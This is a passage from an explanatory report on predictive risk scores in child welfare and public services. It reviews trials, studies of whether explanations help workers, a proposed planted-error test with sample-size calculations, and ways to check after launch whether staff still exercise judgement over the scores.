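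A more recent trial found larger changes. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. With access, supervisors saw the score alongside the usual case records when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access led to more foster care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

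The fall in later reports is encouraging, but reports measure harm less directly than hospital visits do. Some of the fall could also come directly from the extra placements, because children in foster care are less exposed to harm at home. The fall doesn't show whether those placements were good for the children.

### Allegheny County before and after its tool

Allegheny County introduced its tool for all eligible referrals at once, so researchers have had to compare the periods before and after. The county hired two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, for the first evaluation. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) examined accuracy, workload, racial disparities and consistency. It mainly used interrupted time series analysis, which checks whether decisions departed from their earlier trend when the tool was introduced. The county's *Impact Evaluation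 Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges that such methods are less robust than a randomised trial.

The evaluation counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action afterwards, and a decision to close as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Both measures depend on what other people do, so if investigators started opening more cases for the same kinds of family, the hotline's decisions would appear more accurate even if they had not changed. A child whom nobody reports again may be safe, or may be in danger that nobody has noticed. Grimon and Mills say that this evaluation and a later one found smaller racial disparities but less clear effects on children's welfare.

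The later evaluation, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), covers 79,725 general protective services referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before staff had the tool, they investigated referrals involving Black children about 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Afterwards, the gap was about 3 points smaller, and it narrowed by a similar amount among referrals with the same score.

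The racial gap in removals within three months also narrowed, by about 1.7 points, or almost half. To check whether another reform was responsible, the researchers used reports that state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. Any countywide change in practice should have affected racial gaps in removals after those reports, but the tool should not have. The result was similar when the researchers used those reports as a comparison.

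This appears to conflict with Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures, in which the gap in investigations hardly changed, from 7.8 to 7.1 points. But Rittenhouse and colleagues count referrals rather than children, use a much longer baseline period before the tool, and adjust for differences such as the type of allegation. Their result depends on the assumption that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool, which is consistent with the trends before the launch.

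The improvement was concentrated in referrals with high scores, many of which the software marks for investigation by default. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the default. An agency that shows a score without a default might not get the same result.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also report fewer errors of both kinds for Black and white children. But they define an error by whether the authorities later removed the child, and removal is weaker evidence about safety than the Colorado hospital records.

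### Scores at later stages of a case

Some agencies use scores after an investigation has begun. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, used records of more than a million investigations to compare 121 counties in eight states, some of which had adopted such tools. After adoption, investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1% less often. Confirmations fell among Black and Hispanic children but rose among high-risk and poorer children, and the effects varied between counties.

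A fall in confirmations could mean that investigators made fewer mistaken findings or that they missed more maltreatment. Eiermann found no reduction in later confirmations for the same children, so this result does not suggest that the tools made those children safer.

A score could also affect a case in court. In an experiment with invented cases, high scores influenced the decisions of child welfare lawyers and judges, while medium and low scores did so less consistently. Invented cases leave out the hearing, the witnesses and the parents' lawyer, any of which might weaken the effect. Still, agencies have reason to decide in advance whether a score may enter the court file, because it may influence a judge who has little idea what it predicts.

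### Why the studies reach different results

The studies differ in more than their results. The table compares those that examined real cases.

| Study | Design | Decision | What staff saw | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Together?* | Trial randomising households | Whether to investigate | Score of 1 to 20 and removal rates, before the team deliberated | Hospital visits, investigations |
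| Douglas County trial | Trial randomising teams | Whether to investigate | Score of 1 to 20 and placement rates, after a provisional decision | Investigations, discussion time |
| Baron and colleagues | Randomised trial | Which cases need closer scrutiny | Score alongside case records | Placements, services, later referrals |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Morning and afternoon meetings | Whether and how to investigate | Score of 1 to 20 with colours and labels | Investigations and their type |
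| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Before and after | Whether to investigate | Score of 1 to 20, with a default for high scores | Further action, new referrals, disparities |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Before and after, by race | Whether to investigate | Score of 1 to 20, or a default | Racial gaps in investigations and removals |
| Eiermann | Comparison of counties | Whether to confirm maltreatment | Various tools | Confirmed maltreatment |

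The studies seem to disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. In Colorado, access to the score changed neither the number of investigations nor the share of high-scoring children whom teams investigated. If Grimon and Mills had measured only those outcomes, as Haim and Vaithianathan mostly did, they would have concluded that the score had almost no effect. Without an independent measure of harm, researchers cannot tell whether workers ignored the score or used it to choose better among similar-looking families.

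The usefulness of a score also depends on the decision it informs. A hotline team can usually only send an investigator or close the referral, and the law often determines which. Northampton's supervisors were deciding how much attention a case should get, and a forecast can be more useful for that decision. This may be why extra services went to the children with the highest scores in Northampton but not in Colorado.

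Timing is another possible reason. Colorado's teams saw the score before they discussed what to do, so it could shape their questions. Douglas County's teams had already reached a provisional decision, and most defended it. Seeing the score later protects workers' independent judgement but may reduce the score's benefit. No trial has randomly varied the timing on real referrals, so this explanation remains a guess.

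Grimon and Mills suspect that two features of the Colorado design helped workers and the score complement each other. The model did not use the new allegation, so workers knew they had information it lacked, and they made decisions in teams. The county Haim and Vaithianathan studied also had both features, and any effect on decisions there was small, so these features may be useful but do not guarantee a benefit.

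Some of the researchers had a stake in the tools. Rhema Vaithianathan led the development of the tools in Allegheny County, Douglas County and the Colorado trial, and co-wrote two of the studies in the table. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who worked with her on Allegheny's tool, co-wrote one of them. Grimon and Mills did not build the Colorado tool, but its developers ran the randomisation and supplied the scores. The trial is also part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. The hospital records came from outside that group. None of the researchers who studied Douglas County's transcripts helped develop its tool.

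## Whether showing the inputs changes decisions

The trials in Colorado and Northampton County tested access to a score, not to the facts behind it. An input sheet might help workers understand the score better, for instance by letting them predict how it would change if the child had one fewer placement. It might also lead them to trust the score more, notice wrong inputs such as a referral recorded twice, or make better decisions about children.

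Showing the inputs can have one of these effects without the others. A worker may understand that earlier referrals raised a score but never check whether those referrals took place. Extra trust helps only if the score is reliable, and correcting an input makes no difference to a decision that was already right. Evidence that workers like or understand a sheet therefore doesn't show that it protects children.

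### What screeners found helpful

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a dashboard of the same name that explains a risk score to the people who screen referrals. The researchers developed it with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county whose model had 461 inputs. They first gave three teams some past referrals with a score but no explanation. The teams tended to disregard scores that contradicted their intuition, and one told the researchers, "Wish we knew how we got to the score."

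The researchers then designed five displays. Screeners warned that one, which showed similar past cases, could lead to biased or self-fulfilling decisions, so the researchers tested only the other four. The first user study involved 12 data and social scientists with no screening experience, and the second involved 13 screeners. Participants read descriptions of real referrals with the names changed, looked at the score and the displays, and decided whether to investigate. The table shows how often they called each display helpful.

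| Display | What it showed | Screeners (73 case analyses) | Non-experts (75 case analyses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor contributions | How much each input raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Factor distributions | Inputs and removal rates for past children with the same score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if the inputs were different | 16.4% | 22.6% |
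| Overall importance | Which inputs matter most to the model in general | 0% | 0% |

Screeners clearly preferred the contributions page, although it opened by default, which may have inflated the preference. Zytek and colleagues suggest that screeners had too little time for several displays. Teams in the county spent five to ten minutes on a referral, which left only a minute or two for discussion after they went through the details.

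The effect on trust was mixed. When screeners explained why they trusted a score, they most often said that it matched their own intuition (10 answers). Five answers cited the number of factors on the page, for example "Very few risk factors". That number is a poor reason to trust a score because it depends partly on how the developers divided up the data. Three related counts of earlier referrals, for instance, can look like three separate warnings. Other screeners trusted a score less because the model had left out a key fact or given a factor the wrong weight.

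Non-experts reported relying on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for screeners. One non-expert, confused by a case description, decided to "completely defer to the model". Seeing how each input contributed to the score did not prevent this reliance, which should concern any office with many new staff.

The researchers saw no sign that screeners used the explanations to correct the model's errors. Screeners who thought a score was wrong tended to ignore it altogether. The inputs were generated by software while the descriptions came from real referrals, so the two could conflict, and the study could also have shown how participants handled wrong inputs. One participant mentioned such discrepancies, but the researchers did not count them, so it is unclear how many the participants missed.

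The study also could not show whether any decision improved. The artificial inputs had no real outcomes, and there was no comparison group because every participant had access to the explanations. Its most useful results concern design. The final version shows ten factors unless the user asks for more, groups related inputs, and replaces entries such as "Child has siblings: false" with plain statements. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* likewise reports that even a simple model can confuse people if its inputs aren't described plainly.

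### The explanation that the Colorado trial dropped

Workers in the Colorado trial saw scores without reasons, but the researchers had also planned to test explanations. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, lists four groups: no tool, score with explanation, score alone, and explanation alone. Much like Sibyl, the explanation would have shown which inputs raised or lowered the score and included a sandbox.

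The entry describes the score with its explanation as the "primary intervention". The researchers intended the other two versions as supplements and expected those groups to be too small for firm conclusions. But in September 2022, about six months after the trial ended, they added a note that the county had asked for only two groups, one with the score and one without, because four were not feasible. The trial therefore tested the score alone, which was one of the supplementary versions, and did not test the score with its explanation.

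The fall in the harm index, if it is real, shows that a score can help without an explanation, but not whether an explanation would have helped more. *Better Together?* suggests that simplifying an algorithm may support workers better than making it more elaborate, and compares this with research on information overload. If this is right, a sheet with 126 lines could cancel some of the benefit. But a short list of contributions might have saved teams from guessing why a score was high.

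In the Northampton trial, Baron and colleagues compared supervisors who had a score with supervisors who didn't, so the trial doesn't show whether seeing the inputs changes decisions either. No published field trial in social work appears to have randomised whether an input sheet was shown.

### Employment counsellors in Portugal

The nearest field evidence comes from Portugal's public employment service, where counsellors assess whether newly unemployed people are likely to stay out of work for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, researchers gave counsellors at six job centres an XGBoost model's assessment of each person's risk as low, medium or high. The 79 counsellors at three of the centres also saw the six inputs with the most influence, according to SHAP values, while the 77 at the other three did not. The Danish researchers planned to use the same type of model and the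 same explanation method.

Counsellors kept or replaced the model's assessment, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers later checked who had remained unemployed, so they could measure accuracy as well as opinions.

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, analysed 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. Counsellors who saw the explanations were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate when the six inputs did not include a college education, and about 14 points less accurate when they did.

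College education mattered because counsellors tended to think it lowered the risk, while the model associated it with higher risk. The researchers argue that seeing this contradiction distracted counsellors from other relevant facts. Most of the additional loss came from cases in which counsellors overrode the model. This finding is harder to interpret because the explanation may also have affected which cases they overrode.

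A Danish sheet could create similar conflicts. A worker who believes that babies are especially vulnerable might see that a child's young age lowered the score, focus on that line and miss a doubtful placement further down. However, the worker would have been right to object to the effect of age in the first Danish model. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that counsellors' beliefs can contain useful information that the model lacks, and that an organisation cannot know in advance whether such a conflict will help or harm.

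*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier analysis of the experiment, found that explanations made counsellors relatively more confident when the inputs shown were ones that counsellors seemed to consider important. When at least four of the six inputs were of this kind, the effect on confidence was 0.28 points higher on the five-point scale than when none were. This is a form of confirmation bias, because a familiar reason makes a prediction feel more reliable without making it more accurate.

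The harmful result is a serious warning, but the evidence for it is weaker than would be expected from the number of cases. The researchers randomised six job centres rather than the 156 counsellors. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so an analysis based on the centres alone could not produce a two-sided p-value below 10%, however large the difference. The researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from their decisions instead of asking them. The pandemic also disrupted the job market during the follow-up, which may have changed who remained unemployed.

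*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), a less negative report from an overlapping team, found that explanations slightly raised confidence and had a negligible effect on decision quality. If both reports describe the same experiment, as seems likely, the explanations may have done harm in some high-risk cases without changing the overall result much. Neither report found that explanations improved decisions.

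### Experiments on understanding and mistakes

Laboratory experiments can separate effects that field studies combine. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 members of the public to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Every participant saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predictions. The model used either two or all eight of these facts, and some participants also saw the weights it gave to the facts.

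Showing the weights is similar to adding contributions to a sheet that already lists the values. Participants who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting the model's output, so they understood it better. But they did not follow its good predictions significantly more closely.

The researchers also included flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced far too high. Participants who saw the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them from the odd layout. This disadvantage essentially disappeared when the researchers told participants that a flat was unusual. In another experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that making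 an estimate first helped participants notice the unusual layout.

These results support having workers make a first assessment before they see the input sheet, and putting a prominent warning on the sheet about anything unusual, such as "This family moved here three months ago. Earlier records may be missing." But the facts about the flats were correct and the model handled them badly, so the experiments did not test whether people notice a wrong fact.

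People may be more likely to accept wrong information when it comes with an explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people classified birds with AI help. Deliberately wrong or misleading explanations made them less accurate, especially the non-experts. In a similar experiment with architectural styles, wrong explanations also made people worse at the task when they later worked alone. Some studies found that people trusted a system more even when its explanations were wrong, while others found that nonsensical explanations reduced trust.

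An input sheet can mislead even if the software calculates every contribution correctly. If someone has wrongly coded a referral as parental substance abuse, the sheet will list substance abuse as a main reason for the high score. That sounds plausible, so a worker may accept it without opening the original referral letter.

Explanations may also add little to the prediction itself. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that most of the gain in accuracy on a visual reasoning task came from seeing the AI's prediction, and found no significant differences between the extra kinds of support tested. Child welfare decisions are very different from visual puzzles, however.

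### Why feedback may matter

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues covered 74 studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations did not change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answers as they went along.

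Feedback seems to matter when people receive explanations. With explanations but no feedback, people working with an AI performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 standard deviations better, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable. None of the studies randomised feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result.

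The negative figure compares people using an AI with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, so it also does not mean that explanations made people do worse than they would have with a prediction alone. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person improves from 70% to 80% by using it, the combination still counts as worse because the AI alone is right more often.

Child welfare workers rarely get quick or complete feedback, especially on the referrals they close. Portugal's counsellors did not learn how accurate their assessments were either. An agency can't easily fix this for real decisions, but it could give workers practice cases with known input errors and immediately show them which errors they missed.

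### A test with planted errors

A simulation could show, without affecting any family, whether an input sheet helps. Researchers would randomly give social workers one of three versions of the tool: the score alone, the score with the input values, or the score with the input values and their contributions to it. All the workers would assess the same invented case files with the same time limit, and record a first assessment before seeing their version. In some cases, the researchers would plant a wrong input and calculate the score from it.

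One case could be the eight-year-old whose mother is drowsy from her epilepsy medicine. The school's letter is wrongly coded as parental substance abuse, which raises the score from 4 to 9. A worker who sees only the score may find the 9 surprising but cannot see what caused it. The sheet of values includes the line "parental substance abuse: yes", which the worker can compare with the letter. The version with contributions puts that line at the top, so the error should be easier to find.

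Contributions could make other errors harder to find. If the software has lost a child's earlier placement, the sheet will show zero placements. With the median reference case that the Danish researchers chose, that zero contributes nothing to the estimate, so it will not appear among the main reasons. The researchers should therefore plant both errors that add a false fact and errors that remove a true one, and report the results separately, because an improvement on one kind could hide a decline on the other.

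Each possible effect of the sheet needs its own measure.

| Effect | What to measure | Versions to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Better understanding | How accurately workers predict the new score when one input changes | All three |
| More trust | How far workers move towards correct scores, and towards scores based on a planted error | All three |
| Finding wrong inputs | How often workers name the wrong value, and how often they report errors that do not exist | Values, with and without contributions |
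| Better decisions | How often the final decision matches that of experienced workers who saw the correct record | All three |

Workers who see only the score cannot name a wrong value, so including them in the third comparison would guarantee a result that favors the input sheet. They can still say that the score looks unreliable, and their decisions can be compared with everyone else's. The test also needs cases without errors, because otherwise a worker who reports an error every time would get a perfect result. For the last measure, the experienced workers should decide separately, and the researchers should leave out cases on which those workers disagree.

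If enough people take part, a fourth group could see the values without the score, much like the explanation-only group that Colorado planned. If that group did as well as the others, the benefit would come from a tidy summary of the family's file, and the agency might not need a predictive model.

### How many workers the test needs

Suppose that workers who see the values find 30% of the planted errors, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 45% when they add contributions. These percentages are assumptions, since nobody has measured either. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, the number of judgements in each group is:

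n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.45 and p is their average, 0.375. The result is about 163 judgements per group, if the judgements are independent.

Judgements by the same worker are not independent, because a careful worker will find more errors in every case. The intra-worker correlation measures how similar a worker's judgements are, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (always the same result). To account for this, the researchers multiply the required number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of error cases per worker and r is the correlation. With ten such cases and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier of 1.9 raises the requirement to about 310 judgements, or 31 workers per group. The next table shows the requirement for other values of m and r.

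| Error cases per worker | Workers per group if the correlation is 0.1 | Workers per group if the correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 59 |
| 10 | 31 | 46 |
| 20 | 24 | 40 |

The study would need 93 workers in three groups of 31. The Danish pilot had 13 workers and the New Zealand simulation had 54, so several municipalities would have to take part. Detecting the same rise separately for false additions and missing facts, with five cases of each kind per worker, would require 46 workers per group. Detecting a smaller rise, from 30% to 35%, would require 262 per group even with ten error cases per worker, so finding no significant difference among 93 workers would not rule out a modest improvement.

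These numbers don't include cases without errors, which the test would also need. If each worker assessed ten cases with errors and ten without, at ten minutes per case, the test would take more than three hours and would probably need two sessions. Workers would also soon realise that errors were common and check more carefully than they would in the office. The percentages would overstate how many errors workers find in practice, although the comparison between groups would still be useful.

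### Whether the effect would last

A worker who checks every line of the input sheet on the first day may only glance at it six months later. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time.

A tool's overall effect is the sum of its immediate effect, on first use, and its habituation effect, the change that comes with repeated use. Suppose an input sheet raises the share of errors that workers find from 30% to 45% on the first day. The immediate effect is 15 percentage points. If experienced users find only 35%, while workers without the sheet still find 30%, the habituation effect is −10 points and the overall effect is 5. A test in one or two sessions would miss most of that decline.

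This is also a reason to randomise workers instead of individual cases. A worker who has learned from the sheet that the model counts duplicate referrals will remember this in the next case, even if the sheet is hidden. The trial would then underestimate the effect of showing the sheet.

For a longer test, Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Researchers could apply this design to the input sheet by repeating the simulation every month and having participants practise on invented cases in between. Comparing workers who had just lost the sheet with workers who had never had it would show whether relying on it had made the first group better or worse at finding errors in the case file themselves.

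## Checking after launch whether people still decide

Once a score is in daily use, an agency needs to know whether its workers still weigh it or have begun to defer to it. The easiest figure to calculate is how often their decisions match the score, but the agency can't tell from that figure alone.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reports this figure in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It accepts that the figure may reflect trust in the tool, but asks whether the officers were still using their own judgement.

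Suppose decisions match the score 90% of the time in two child welfare offices. In the first, workers' own assessments matched it 88% of the time before they saw it, so the score changed very little. In the second, only 60% matched beforehand. Workers there may be deferring too readily to the score, or it may be helping them notice things they had missed.

A low agreement rate doesn't prove that people are correcting the tool's errors either. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence that US judges often detain defendants whom a risk tool recommends releasing, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. These judges overrode the tool, but in ways that introduced new inconsistencies.

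An agency should therefore not set a target for overrides. Workers who had to reject one score in ten could choose which ones at random. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists override frequency as a figure to track, but says that a system needing frequent intervention has a design fault.

### Poland: 0.58% of profiles changed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined the help they could apply for. A counsellor interviewed each person and ticked answers on a form, and the software added up points from 24 questions. About a third of people got the third profile, which excluded them from most job programmes. They had no right of appeal, but the counsellor could change the profile.

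Counsellors rarely changed a profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites a 2015 labour ministry document showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* similarly reports "just under 1 in 100". Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew about the option but seldom used it.

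Counsellors had to justify any change to a profile in writing, and the software displayed a warning that every change was registered. They also had little time, with 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014 and an average interview of 5.2 minutes that December. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later study of the same system, concludes that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape how well frontline staff can oversee an algorithm.

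The override rate does not count the judgement counsellors used when fitting people's answers into the form, so it does not show that the computer settled everything else. The form listed 22 obstacles to finding work but not homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whose main problem was having no address. Some staff also adjusted profiles to meet the unemployed person's expectations, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019).

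Child welfare agencies could miss the same thing. One Allegheny worker held back when entering allegations for fear of raising the score unfairly. To detect this, an agency has to log changes to the referral's codes, especially those workers make after first seeing a score.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 44% of job centres told the government it was useless in their daily work. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that the system breached the constitution. The commissioner objected mainly that the government, not parliament, had decided what data the tool could use. The government withdrew profiling in 2019 (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*), about four years after the ministry learned the override figure in 2015.

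### A silent run as the baseline

To measure a score's influence, an agency needs to know what workers would have decided without it. In a silent run, the software calculates and stores a score for every new referral but hides it from everyone handling the case. The agency then compares the workers' decisions with the hidden scores.

Allegheny County has a baseline of this kind, but constructed it retrospectively. For a comparison the county's Department of Human Services published in April 2024, researchers calculated the scores staff would have seen for referrals from January 2013 to June 2016, before the launch. They then compared the investigation rates at each score with those from July 2019 to December 2020. The county acknowledges that such a comparison shows the tool's effect only under strong assumptions. The two periods are three years apart, and the county changed both the model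 and its default rules in between.

A live silent run also saves the inputs as they stood on the day, whereas a retrospective score may use records that someone has since corrected. Staff can compare some of the saved inputs with the case files to find software faults before the score affects anyone. They might have found Allegheny's false zeros this way.

Before a silent run starts, the agency has to decide what to do about families whose referrals are closed but whose hidden scores are very high. If a child in one of these families then comes to harm, the agency will have held a warning that nobody read. It could let a separate reviewer see the highest scores and reopen cases, as long as the analysis uses the workers' original decisions. A silent run also processes families' data, so in Europe the agency needs a legal basis and has to tell the families.

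The baseline becomes less useful as staff and policies change. An agency can keep it current by continuing to hide the score for a small random share of households after launch, much as the Colorado trial did for one of its groups.

### An invented example

In this invented example, auditors take high-scoring referrals from the silent run and from the months after launch. They check the inputs against the original records and recalculate the scores. This shows which referrals scored high only because of wrong inputs.

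| High-scoring referrals | Investigated while scores were hidden | Investigated once scores were shown | Rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs correct | 70% | 85% | 15 |
| High score caused by wrong inputs | 40% | 55% | 15 |

If nothing else changed, showing the scores raised the investigation rate by 15 percentage points. The 85% agreement rate greatly overstates their influence, because staff would have investigated 70% of these referrals anyway.

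Staff investigate far fewer of the referrals with wrong scores (second row), but the gap was already 30 points when the scores were hidden, so it comes from what they read in the file. Seeing the score raised the investigation rate equally in both groups. If staff could tell wrong scores from correct ones, the second figure in that row would have stayed close to 40%. Instead, for every 100 referrals with wrong scores, 15 more families face an investigation because of a data error.

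The auditors should check both periods for errors in the same way, without knowing what the workers decided. They cannot rely on errors that workers report, because nobody saw the input sheets during the silent run, and afterwards workers report only the errors they notice.

Small numbers make these estimates very uncertain. With 200 correctly scored referrals in each period, the 95% confidence interval for the first rise runs from about 7 to 23 points. With only 40 wrongly scored referrals in each, the interval for the second runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 37. A small municipality would have to combine its data with others' to draw a conclusion. It should also make the same comparison for low scores, where gaps in a family's record could lead staff to close more referrals.

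### What to log and review

The EDPS checklist, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends recording and analysing every override and auditing a sample of decisions, for instance 10%, that includes both positive and negative outcomes. *Human review*, audit guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, adds that organisations should record the reason for each override and set acceptable error rates in advance. Child welfare agencies need equally good records of when workers agree with the score, because a worker who defers to it leaves no override to analyse.

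| What to log | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First and final assessments | How often and how far workers move towards the score | Workers may enter any rating to unlock the score |
| Whether and when the worker opened the input sheet | Final decisions that came before the sheet, or without it | Opening a sheet is not the same as reading it |
| Reasons for overrides | Facts the model lacked, and repeated complaints about one input | Workers may paste in a stock phrase |
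| Corrected inputs | Workers' corrections compared with the errors auditors find | Fewer corrections can mean better data or less checking |
| Outcomes of overrides | Later harm after workers reject a high or a low score | The agency learns little about families it does not visit |
| Differences between teams and groups of families | Teams that never disagree, or groups whose scores workers often reject | Teams may handle different kinds of referral |
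| Change over time | First assessments that drift towards the score, or less time per case | Workers may have learned from the score or given up on it |

Agencies should break these figures down by score. The ICO notes that in recruitment, a manager may weigh up a successful candidate's whole application but reject another with one click because of a low automated score. A child welfare team might likewise discuss every case that scores 10 and close every case that scores 1 without reading it, and its average figures would still look acceptable.

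Having two workers separately assess some referrals without a score also helps. If they agree with each other 75% of the time, but workers who see the score agree with it 95% of the time, workers are probably basing many of their decisions on the score.

The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret, and the fading effects that Haim and Vaithianathan reported are ambiguous in the same way. The EDPS suggests periodically testing how staff decide without the system. Poor results would suggest that staff had come to depend on it.

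### Planted errors in daily work

Logs record the errors that workers catch, but an audit of past cases may contain too few of the errors they miss. Airport security avoids this problem with software called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends similar checks for people who oversee algorithms, and the ICO suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

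The planted-error trial described earlier would compare versions of the input sheet under test conditions. A check after launch would show whether workers still look for errors during normal work. The EDPS checklist allows such checks only if they do not affect individuals, so an agency must never alter a real family's score. It could instead add an invented referral to the queue, with a wrong value on its input sheet. Once the worker recorded a decision, the software would withdraw the referral and reveal the error.

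Workers should know that invented referrals exist, but not which ones they are. Someone also has to play the school or the health visitor, because a careful worker will phone them. The checks take time away from real children, so the agency will want to skip them when the office is busy, but that is probably when workers are most likely to defer to the score.

If 12 workers each get one invented referral a month and find 60% of the errors, the margin of error over a year is about 8 percentage points for the whole office and about 28 points for one worker. The results can therefore help the agency judge the tool but are a poor basis for judging individual staff.

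### How a score can prove itself right

An agency will also want to check whether the scores are still accurate, but the scores influence the outcomes they would be checked against. Hansen and colleagues call this self-validation. A very high score alarms a social worker, who places the child outside the home. The model was predicting placement, so its prediction counts as correct even if the child was never in danger.

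Suppose 100 children have a score of 10, and caseworkers would place 18 of them without seeing the scores. If seeing the scores leads them to place 6 more, the placement rate rises from 18% to 24%. The model then seems a third better at identifying high-risk children, even though the children and their scores are the same. A low score can also look correct because it led a worker to close the referral, so nobody visited the family and the child was not placed.

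A high score can cause the investigation that makes a removal possible. Hiding the score from investigators and caseworkers therefore reduces its effect on removals but does not eliminate it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services goes too far when it concludes that the score cannot affect removals because these workers never see it.

One partial remedy is to use outcomes that the agency does not control, such as the hospital records in the Colorado trial. But if a high score leads to a placement that prevents an injury, the hospital has no injury to record, and a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Injuries may also go unrecorded if nobody takes the child to a doctor.

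Outcomes from the silent run are better for judging the model, because hidden scores could not have influenced anyone. After launch, households whose scores stay hidden provide the same kind of evidence. Placement is still only a proxy outcome, so the agency could also ask experienced workers to read a sample of files, including closed ones, without seeing the scores.

### When to redesign or suspend the tool

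The agency should decide before launch which results would make it stop using the tool, because stopping will be harder once money and reputations are invested in it. The following rules are a reasonable starting point.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The software loses or invents records for many families | Suspend the score at once and review the decisions it may have affected |
| Showing scores raises investigations as much for wrong scores as for correct ones | Hide the scores until a new design passes a test |
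| Workers miss most planted errors | Redesign the input sheet and test again, and suspend the score if the result does not improve |
| Workers often reject high scores for one group, such as teenagers, and independent reviewers agree with them | Change the model or stop scoring that group |
| Workers rarely open the sheet because they have no time | Reduce caseloads or shorten the sheet, and suspend the score if neither is possible |
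| Accuracy falls among households whose scores are hidden | Suspend the score and investigate the model and its data |

Someone needs the power to act on these findings. The EDPS recommends giving operators "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault. The ICO advises having a fallback, such as a return to manual work, and agreeing how long it will last. A fallback is only realistic if the office still has people who can assess a referral without a score.

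### Green's objection to human oversight

Green doubts an assumption behind all this monitoring, that people can oversee an algorithm if the agency arranges their work well. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including documents about Allegheny's tool. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, others require that staff keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require. They tend to follow bad advice, reject good advice and give extra weight to whatever factor the algorithm emphasises.

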